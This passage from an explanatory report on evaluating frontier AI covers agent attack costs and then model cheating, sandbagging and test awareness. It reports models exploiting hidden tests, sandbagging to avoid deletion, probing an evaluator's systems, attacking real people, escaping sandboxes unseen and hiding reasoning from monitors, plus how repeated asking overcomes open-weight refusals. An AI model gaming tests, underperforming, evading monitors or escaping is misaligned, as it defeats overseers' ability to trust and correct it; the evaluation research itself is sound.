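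At $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of a specialist's time. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, though it can't say by how much. If an expert would need at least the same 20 hours, the expert would cost at least $2,000, more than ten times as much as the model.

Since every run succeeded, the cost per attempt is also roughly the cost per success. But 12 successes don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, and with that success rate each success would cost about $215. The median can also be well below the average if a few runs are expensive. If ten runs had cost $168 each and two had cost $1,000 each, the median would still be $168, but the average, which the formula requires, would be $307.

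Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI's conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI ran the models without their safeguards, and the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold in the network.

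A real attacker would have to pay for that foothold and get past the safeguards, and might lose everything if a defender noticed. AISI plans to test the next version of the network both from outside and with a foothold, which should show how much of the cost comes from getting in.

Other conditions may have made the attack harder or the estimate too high. The models had no internet access, and better elicitation might have made them faster. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. $168 is therefore a reasonable estimate for this model in this simulation, but it is probably too low for an intruder who starts outside a company with an alert security team.

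### Why costs are hard to estimate

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The model had no public price during the tests. Evaluators in this position have to use an older model's price or the developer's estimate. A model that a developer keeps for its own staff may never have a price.

Cost estimates based on an older model can be misleading. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks it used only about a third as many tokens, so the work cost about the same. On a broader set of tests, its token savings did not make up for the higher price. An evaluator who combined the new price with the older model's token use would have overestimated the cost of coding about threefold.

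Caching matters at least as much. On November 18, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison, listed OpenAI's price for a million tokens as $8 for new input, $40 for output and 40 cents for cached text. Take the run described earlier, with 4 million cached tokens, 800,000 tokens of new input and 200,000 of output:

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price each kind of token separately | $1.60 + $6.40 + $8.00 | $16.00 |
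| Treat cached text as new input | $32.00 + $6.40 + $8.00 | $46.40 |
| Multiply all tokens by the average of the input and output prices | 5 million at $24 per million | $120.00 |

(The first line leaves out any extra charge for storing text in the cache. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added 25% to the input price for this.)

Caching also makes it hard to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. Between the two models' launches, OpenAI's list price fell by 20% for input and output but by 60% for cached text. If AISI used those list prices and nearly all the tokens were cached, the price cut alone could explain most of the saving. If few were cached, the newer model must have used far fewer tokens.

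Many models also reason at length before they answer. Developers often hide this reasoning but charge for it as output. If an agent writes 50,000 visible tokens and 450,000 hidden ones, its output costs $20 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, but an estimate based on the visible transcript would be only $2.

Even an accurate bill can differ from the cost of running the model, because a developer may add a profit or sell at a loss, and large customers negotiate discounts. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that sellers offered one model at three different prices on the day of its release. The gap between price and running cost matters most when someone has the weights and pays for chips and electricity instead of tokens. The AI Security Institute estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. These figures use the developers'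 advertised prices, but the institute ran the models through other providers and warns that real costs may vary.

### Are the most capable agents becoming more expensive?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much it costs to reach METR's time horizons. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If horizons and total costs both tripled each year, the hourly cost would stay the same. If costs grew faster than horizons, the newest abilities would become less and less affordable, and METR's chart would show what was possible well before it became practical.

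Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that METR had not designed its runs to measure cost. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets agents run until their performance levels off. Some models level off just before testing ends and others long before, so METR can spend many times what it needed to get the same performance.

Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's horizon grows with the spending allowed per task. For each model, Ord found a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

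At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

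Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had based its prices for some OpenAI models on the price of an older model, o1, which might have made them look several times more expensive than they were.

A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong reached the opposite conclusion using METR's data on individual runs. It estimated the cost of each run by multiplying its token count by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It then divided this by the cost of a person doing the same task, and took the median for successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon. For current frontier models, the median was roughly 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from one model to the next. When the reply counted only successes that cost less than 1/32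 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

GPT-5 illustrates why the two methods give different results. It completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, yet Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 per task for a horizon in that range. The budget is a cap, and most runs cost far less. METR fits the horizon to all the tasks, so expensive successes on much longer tasks also lengthen it. In effect, Ord divided the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. According to the reply, this overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

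The reply is more convincing about the cost of a typical success, but its 3% figure leaves out failures. At the 50% horizon there is one failure for every success. If failures cost the same as successes, the cost per success is about 6% of the human cost, and if they cost three times as much, about 12%. Models may also succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. The token prices are rough too, since METR's data mostly don't separate input from output. The reply's averaging method also turned $16 into $120 in the table above, so agents may be even cheaper than the reply suggests if the token counts include cached text. The approximation was reasonable when checked against a few runs with known costs.

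Ord's budgets still help an evaluator decide how much spending to allow per task. Someone may want to do one very difficult task, and a budget based on the median cost of the tasks a model can manage may be far too low for it. But his figures don't establish that AI agents' work is becoming more expensive relative to human work. Both analyses also use METR's tasks, which are mostly software, so neither estimates the cost of a biological or chemical attack.

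### How fast a given ability becomes cheaper

Ord compared models that were at the frontier when they came out. The trend in an ability's price after the first model acquires it matters more for catastrophic risk, because an ability that is dangerous this year will still be dangerous when a cheaper model has it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to another of Ord's essays, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

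Other estimates differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Zhu finds that the price of an existing model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Most of the improvement comes from new models that offer more for the same price or less. For example, Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that GPT-6 Sol arrived in September 2026 at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and with better benchmark scores. OpenAI attributed the lower price to more efficient running and caching.

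Economists estimate how fast the price per token falls at a constant level of capability. Zhu puts the fall at about 40% a year, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts it at 71%, or a little more than threefold. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses. Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to complete a task with any model, reasoning setting and token budget. In September 2026, it estimated that this cost was falling 13-fold a year.

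The table applies each estimate to the earlier example, in which a success costs $400, and assumes that the estimated rate holds for two years. For the per-token estimates, it also assumes that the number of tokens and the success rate stay the same.

| Estimate | Annual fall | Cost of the $400 success after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, per token | 40% | $144 |
| Round figure for illustration | threefold | $44 |
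| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, per token | 71% | $34 |
| Epoch AI, fixed capability, slow end | fivefold | $16 |
| Epoch AI, fixed capability, fast end | tenfold | $4 |
| Epoch AI, per task | 13-fold | $2.40 |

The per-task measure is closest to an attacker's situation, because an attacker can use whichever model is cheapest. It is also harder to estimate. Zhu's own series of prices per completed task did not establish a decline, but it covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's data on the cheapest options, so it can't rule out the 13-fold figure. Prices also fall unevenly. Half of the total fall in Zhu's per-token index happened in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

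The estimates of the fastest price declines rely on benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well. Epoch AI warns that such models seem more brittle in other uses, and the AI Security Institute's results fit this. On short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. But on The Last Ones, a test of a long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. The price of short, well-defined steps may therefore fall much faster than the price of a long attack.

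If costs fall threefold a year, the cost of one success would drop from $40,000 to $400 in a little over four years. At 13-fold a year, it would take less than two years. At either rate, a high price today is a reason to expect some delay before many people can afford the ability, but only weak evidence that they never will.

### Whose costs matter

A lone misuser has a small budget and usually little skill, so access and expertise may cost more than the tokens. In an earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation, people attempting hacking challenges generally struggled even with AI assistance. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The agent almost eliminated the cost of human expertise, at least on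 challenges of this kind.

Safeguards can restore some of the cost of misuse. OpenAI, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, released the model with tighter protections and limits the more permissive version to approved security users. A misuser would have to get around those protections and avoid losing the account. Safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to get around. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the AI Security Institute's tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts. For a lone misuser, the relevant cost is therefore that of the cheapest sufficiently capable model they can get to comply, including the time spent getting it to comply.

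Even a few hundred thousand dollars is rarely an obstacle for a state, and a large budget lets it make enough runs to get rare successes. With $1 million, a state could pay for 10,000 runs at $100 each, which would give it a 63% chance of at least one success even if only one run in 10,000 worked. An evaluator who had made even a hundred runs would almost certainly have seen none. The state would still need targets it could attack repeatedly without detection, and it would have to recognise the run that worked. If it had stolen the weights, it would not pay for tokens, but it would need chips that it could otherwise use for other work.

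In the early threat model of an agent that acquires money and copies itself, the agent has to earn more than it spends. If a success costs $400 and a customer pays $2,000 for the job, one success pays for five more. But if anyone can hire the same model, competition will push the price towards $400. The agent also has to find customers and collect payment. The Ord dispute matters most for this threat, because an agent that costs $350 an hour can't support itself on work for which people charge $120. An agent that costs 6% of the human price can easily do so until competitors catch up.

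A developer's chips limit how many copies of its own model it can run at once. That number is the total tokens the chips can process per second, divided by the tokens one agent uses per second. If 1,000 chips each process 1,000 tokens a second and an agent uses 50, the developer can run 20,000 copies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If this developer's capacity to run agents grew at the same rate, it could run 92,000 copies a year later.

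For automated AI research, the number of copies and the speed at which they work matter more than the price per token, because the developer can give its own research priority over paying customers. The same calculation applies to a rogue deployment inside the company. Agents that secretly used 1% of those 1,000 chips could run 200 copies without paying for tokens, so their main risk would be that someone noticed the missing capacity.

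## Cheating, deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

A cost per success, like a time horizon, is meaningful only if the evaluator can tell success from failure. A model's behaviour can make this difficult.

A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in a test or breaks the test's rules instead of solving the task. This raises the score, so the evaluator may credit the model with a dangerous ability it lacks. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers the score and can make a dangerous model look safe. The effect of recognising a test on the score varies, but a model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test will look more trustworthy than it is.

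When a developer is trying to show that a release is safe, undetected cheating therefore leads it to overstate the risk, while sandbagging and good behaviour put on for a test lead it to understate the risk. Detected cheating can also lead to an understatement, because if an evaluator marks the cheats as failures, the score may fall below what the agent could have achieved honestly.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to score a cheat

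In June 2026, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests used for marking. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

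| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The agent would not have solved the task honestly |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | They would have gone like the remaining runs |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The agent would have solved the task honestly, or the cheat was as good as a solution |

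Each treatment of cheating runs has a rationale. METR normally counts them as failures because the agent did not do what the task required, and this keeps the result comparable with those of earlier models. Dropping the runs treats them as missing data, since an agent that took the answer has not shown whether it could have worked it out. Counting them as successes is the cautious choice, as it was for spurious failures, because an attacker has no reason to follow a test's rules and finding a hidden answer can take hacking skill.

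How cheating is counted matters so much because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test a model this capable. Suppose an agent attempts one of them six times, solves it once, fails twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 17% if the cheats count as failures, 33% if they are excluded and 67% if they count as successes. Only the last figure puts the task within the agent's 50% horizon. If cheats count as successes on several long tasks, the fitted curve may stay above 50% across the suite's whole range, and the horizon then has to be extrapolated.

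METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the cheats left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. The lowest figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval covers only statistical error, not uncertainty about how to score a cheat. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the rate METR reported in November.

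METR therefore based its conclusion about automated research on the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores. These suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both are weaker evidence than a direct measurement. A trend is least useful when a model departs from it, and the scores came from OpenAI, which wanted to release Sol and had the right to approve METR's text. The conclusion was still reasonable, because full automation would have required a large jump and there was no other evidence of one.

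### How common cheating is

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests without being prompted. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target and probing the test software for the answer. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the transcripts. Because this monitor misses some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower limits.

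More capable models did not cheat more or less often overall. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trained the model. If so, evaluators cannot predict it from a model's general ability and have to measure it for each new model.

Cheating distorts results most on hard tasks, even if the agent tries to cheat equally often on every task. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 5% of its attempts at any task. Cheats then make up about one in 17 apparent successes on a task that it solves honestly 80% of the time, but half of them on a task that it solves honestly 5% of the time. METR's Frontier Risk Report, a study of models at four developers, found such cases. According to METR's June progress report, agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks.

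Researchers disagree about how far models know they are cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that the models it caught cheating knew users did not want this and did it anyway. AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. When AISI asked models about their actions, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. The distinction matters for risk because clearer instructions could fix a misunderstanding but not a willingness to break known rules.

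Cheating is evidence about a model's propensities even when it leaves the score unchanged, so an evaluator who records only the score can miss the most important result. An accidental fault made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The agent failed the task, but it also wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

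### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging differs from an ordinary elicitation gap because more attempts or a better scaffold may not reduce it. A model could also sandbag selectively, scoring normally on general benchmarks and badly only on tests of dangerous abilities, so evaluators would see no sign of it in the other results.

The first experiments, in 2024, showed that models could deliberately underperform when someone gave them a reason. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes two of them. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did so on questions it otherwise answered correctly. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower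 than it did without that warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

These results show that models can underperform deliberately, but not that they do so routinely. The second result is more worrying because nobody told the model to fail. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a similar case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though it had no instruction to preserve itself. But in both cases the model had information that a high score would have bad consequences for it. Ordinary tests don't usually include this information, though a model could infer it from a developer's published safety policy.

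Later, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging models in a contest between two teams. The red team fine-tuned five models, training some to underperform on certain tests and others as decoys, which kept their full performance but were meant to confuse the blue team. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. According to UK AISI, the contest evaluated ten detection methods.

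Methods that looked only at the number of correct answers did badly. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites 2025 work in which models concealed their abilities well enough to evade such methods. A contest with five models is too small to give a precise detection rate. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five correctly.

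Another approach comes from clinical psychology, where examiners use multiple-choice tests to identify people who feign memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a person who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as someone who guesses, so a much lower score means that they recognised the right answers and avoided them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get 25 right on average, and would get ten or fewer right in under one in a thousand tests.

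The study tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform, but the test did not work. The models favoured answers in particular positions on the list rather than avoiding the right ones. In the follow-up, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Such a pattern might reveal sandbagging even when the number of correct answers looks normal. So far, however, it is only a clue from a small model following instructions, and a frontier model with its own reason to underperform may behave differently. A score well below chance is still strong evidence of sandbagging, but the test can't rule it out when a model scores at or above chance.

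*Propensities Please* (2026) includes a test for sandbagging that compares a model's scores on harmless questions with and without a misleading label, rather than examining the pattern of its answers. The label presents the questions as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation, the "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery". If the score falls when only the label has changed, a lack of ability can't be the reason. Evaluators can run this comparison without any dangerous material. The researchers also instructed the model to underperform covertly on such evaluations, so the experiment tests whether the comparison detects sandbagging, not how often models do it unprompted.

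No study has yet shown how often a frontier model deliberately underperforms on a real evaluation. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but it listed that possibility among the limitations of its argument.

### Recognising a test

AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

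A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect its choices. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on Mythos 5.2's choices by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of the model, an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because the 43% would include both transcripts in which the model merely mentions the test in its answer and transcripts in which it drops a harmful plan.

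*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because it more often suspects it is being tested. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence an evaluator could lose if a model is aware that it may be in a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a safety test. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. Now suppose that in 96% of the runs it considered whether it was being tested, and that it would misbehave only when it had not. Only the other 40 runs would then be informative, and the same rule would give an upper limit of 7.5%. This is the worst case, since a model may notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would.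 But the evaluator can't choose between 0.3% and 7.5% without knowing how awareness affects behaviour.

Models' written output is also a poor measure of whether they recognise a test. IAPS cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5 did not always state its awareness.

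How often a model recognises tests should also be compared with how often it suspects one in ordinary use, because a model that always suspected a test would identify every real one without being able to tell tests from ordinary use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both how readily models raise the question of whether they are being tested and how well they can distinguish a test from deployment, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

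Some experimental evidence suggests that tests make a model look safer than it is when the model is aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of the test and less when researchers increased it.

The belief that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

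Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation isn't real. This is sensible because a model could mistakenly think the same thing outside a test. Evaluators who follow this advice will give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour. Tests can still find problems in models that may recognise they are being tested. UK AISI named evaluation awareness as a limit on its sabotage tests, but in those tests Mythos Preview still continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

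### What an evaluator can check

Reading transcripts is the most direct way to check for cheating, and it catches a good deal of it. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has inflated the results. Asking models whether they cheated is less reliable, because they did not consistently admit it.

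A model's written reasoning can help evaluators detect cheating and sandbagging, particularly on hard tasks. METR judged in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, partly because another AI model had reviewed its reasoning. METR also ran an experiment in which models could answer some very difficult questions only with clues. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

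Models' written reasoning will reveal less as they need to write less of it. In AISI's December tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The previous best model could do this only for problems that take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when asked, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

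Monitors that see only actions can also miss misbehaviour. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A clean action log is therefore stronger evidence against long, complicated misbehaviour than against a single short step.

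To prevent cheating, evaluators can harden the tasks by repairing faults, keeping the answers and marking software out of the agent's reach, and blocking access to machines outside the task. This makes a success more convincing, but nobody can anticipate every loophole. Each repair also changes the test, so evaluators have to rerun older models or give up comparing them with newer ones. A model that cannot cheat in a test may still cheat once deployed, so evaluators who want to measure its propensity to cheat also need to record its attempts.

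Evaluators can also vary the instructions. METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task both influence how often models cheat. Many of the earlier cases were probably misunderstandings if cheating almost disappears when the rules are explicit, and probably not if it continues. To test for sandbagging, evaluators can similarly change what they tell the model about the purpose of the test. But new wording may change several things at once, including how difficult the task seems and how much it looks like a test. A model that follows an explicit rule in a test may also ignore it elsewhere.

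Fine-tuning a model on correct answers may recover an ability it was withholding. A large improvement after very little training suggests the ability was already there, but it doesn't prove sandbagging, because honest models also improve when training corrects bad habits. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the training may not have brought it out, as Redwood Research warned.

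Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can also look for signs of awareness of being tested that never appear in its text, or alter its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access, and notes that testers altered Mythos Preview's internal activity in this way. Internal signals still have to be interpreted. Anthropic's 43% figure, for example, depends on an AI judge's assessment of whether an internal signal influenced a choice.

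Finally, evaluators can ask the developer how it trained the model. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. For a later OpenAI model, METR relied partly on finding no important changes in architecture or training incentives. An especially useful question is whether the developer penalised undesirable thoughts in the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing them. OpenAI had avoided penalising such thoughts when it trained Sol.

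An outsider usually has to take these answers on trust, and even an honest developer may not know everything its training has taught a model. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said that answering this question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, and that a traditional test before release is not enough.

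## Assessing risk when tests no longer set an upper limit

In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but the results didn't establish one. METR (2026) reported that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. To set a limit by testing alone, METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks.

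METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on weaknesses it had seen. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also considered the trend. The results looked roughly in line with past progress, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

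Such weaknesses matter less when a person works with the model. Mythos 5 chooses poor measures of success, for example, but a researcher can choose the measure and leave the rest to the model. A model could therefore make researchers much faster even if it falls well short of replacing them.

### What evaluators add to the tests

Some of METR's newer tests are open-ended. METR's June progress report describes eight challenge tasks set for its Frontier Risk Report, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. People usually have to read such work to judge it, which is slow, and eight tasks are too few for a meaningful success rate. But the tasks require skills that automatically marked tests tend to leave out, such as deciding what matters.

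Evaluators also question the developer. METR has a questionnaire for this and can reuse the answers. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated the answers it had given for the Frontier Risk Report. Interviews with the developer's staff serve a similar purpose, since they use new models every day on work that outsiders never see.

Anthropic now relies heavily on its staff's experience of using its models. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the most important evidence was that staff had used it extensively in their work and it did not seem close to replacing them. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was or ignored key instructions.

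Anthropic also built a test, CoBench, from problems its engineers had already solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from before the problem was solved and has to find the cause. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below the older Claude Opus 5, although staff thought it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. CoBench is closer to real research than most benchmarks, but outsiders can't run it because it relies on Anthropic's internal records.

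People's estimates of how much AI speeds them up are weaker evidence. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the effect. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about risk, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

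Finally, METR considers the absence of observed incidents, which is stronger evidence if someone would probably have noticed one. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 30% chance that a company's agents sometimes try to seize computing power, and the company reports no such case. If the company would have had an 80% chance of catching and reporting any such attempts, the evaluator's estimate should fall to 8%, but if that chance was only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 26%.

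### Three Claude models in the autumn of 2026

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the company's "AI R&D Intel" team. METR then ran three tests of its own. In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest, the agent tries to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Sunlight requires open-ended research and a written report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests conceptual reasoning.

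Mythos 5.1 did much better on the speedrun than earlier Claude models, but was still below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA, which need the most judgement. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression. METR thought the speedrun result was consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills that matter for AI research, though Anthropic might have optimised the model's training for similar tasks. METR suspected that these skills alone would not fully automate or drastically accelerate AI research, because much of it provides less feedback than a speedrun.

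For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked more broadly whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. No test of Opus 5.5 could settle the second question, which is about the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with the company's assessment.

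METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 (Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards) on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on the speedrun, Anthropic's questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher.

| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 1 | September 22 | November 9 |
| METR's tests | Speedrun, Sunlight, LMCA | Five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA | Chiefly the speedrun |
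| Access | API, 10 business days | API, 10 business days | API |
| Conclusion on AI research | Skills probably not enough for full automation or drastic acceleration | Consistent, according to Anthropic, with no sustained AI-driven doubling of pace | Full automation unlikely |
| Stated confidence | Tentative | Preliminary | Uncertain |

The assessment relies heavily on the speedrun. It tests one part of AI research well, but it has a clear, continuous score, which is the kind of task models do best on, and a developer can train for it. METR also used a source it could not disclose to become more confident about the most Mythos 5.1 could do, so readers can't judge how much that source mattered.

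The Mythos 5.2 summary was also out of date when it appeared. METR had made its observations by September 23, nearly seven weeks earlier. METR had since finished a much deeper study of Anthropic, which included the same version of the model, and referred readers to that study for its broader view.

### From single models to whole companies

The deeper study came out of a plan that METR (2025) had announced the previous November. METR would periodically assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI, instead of focusing on one model at a time, and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

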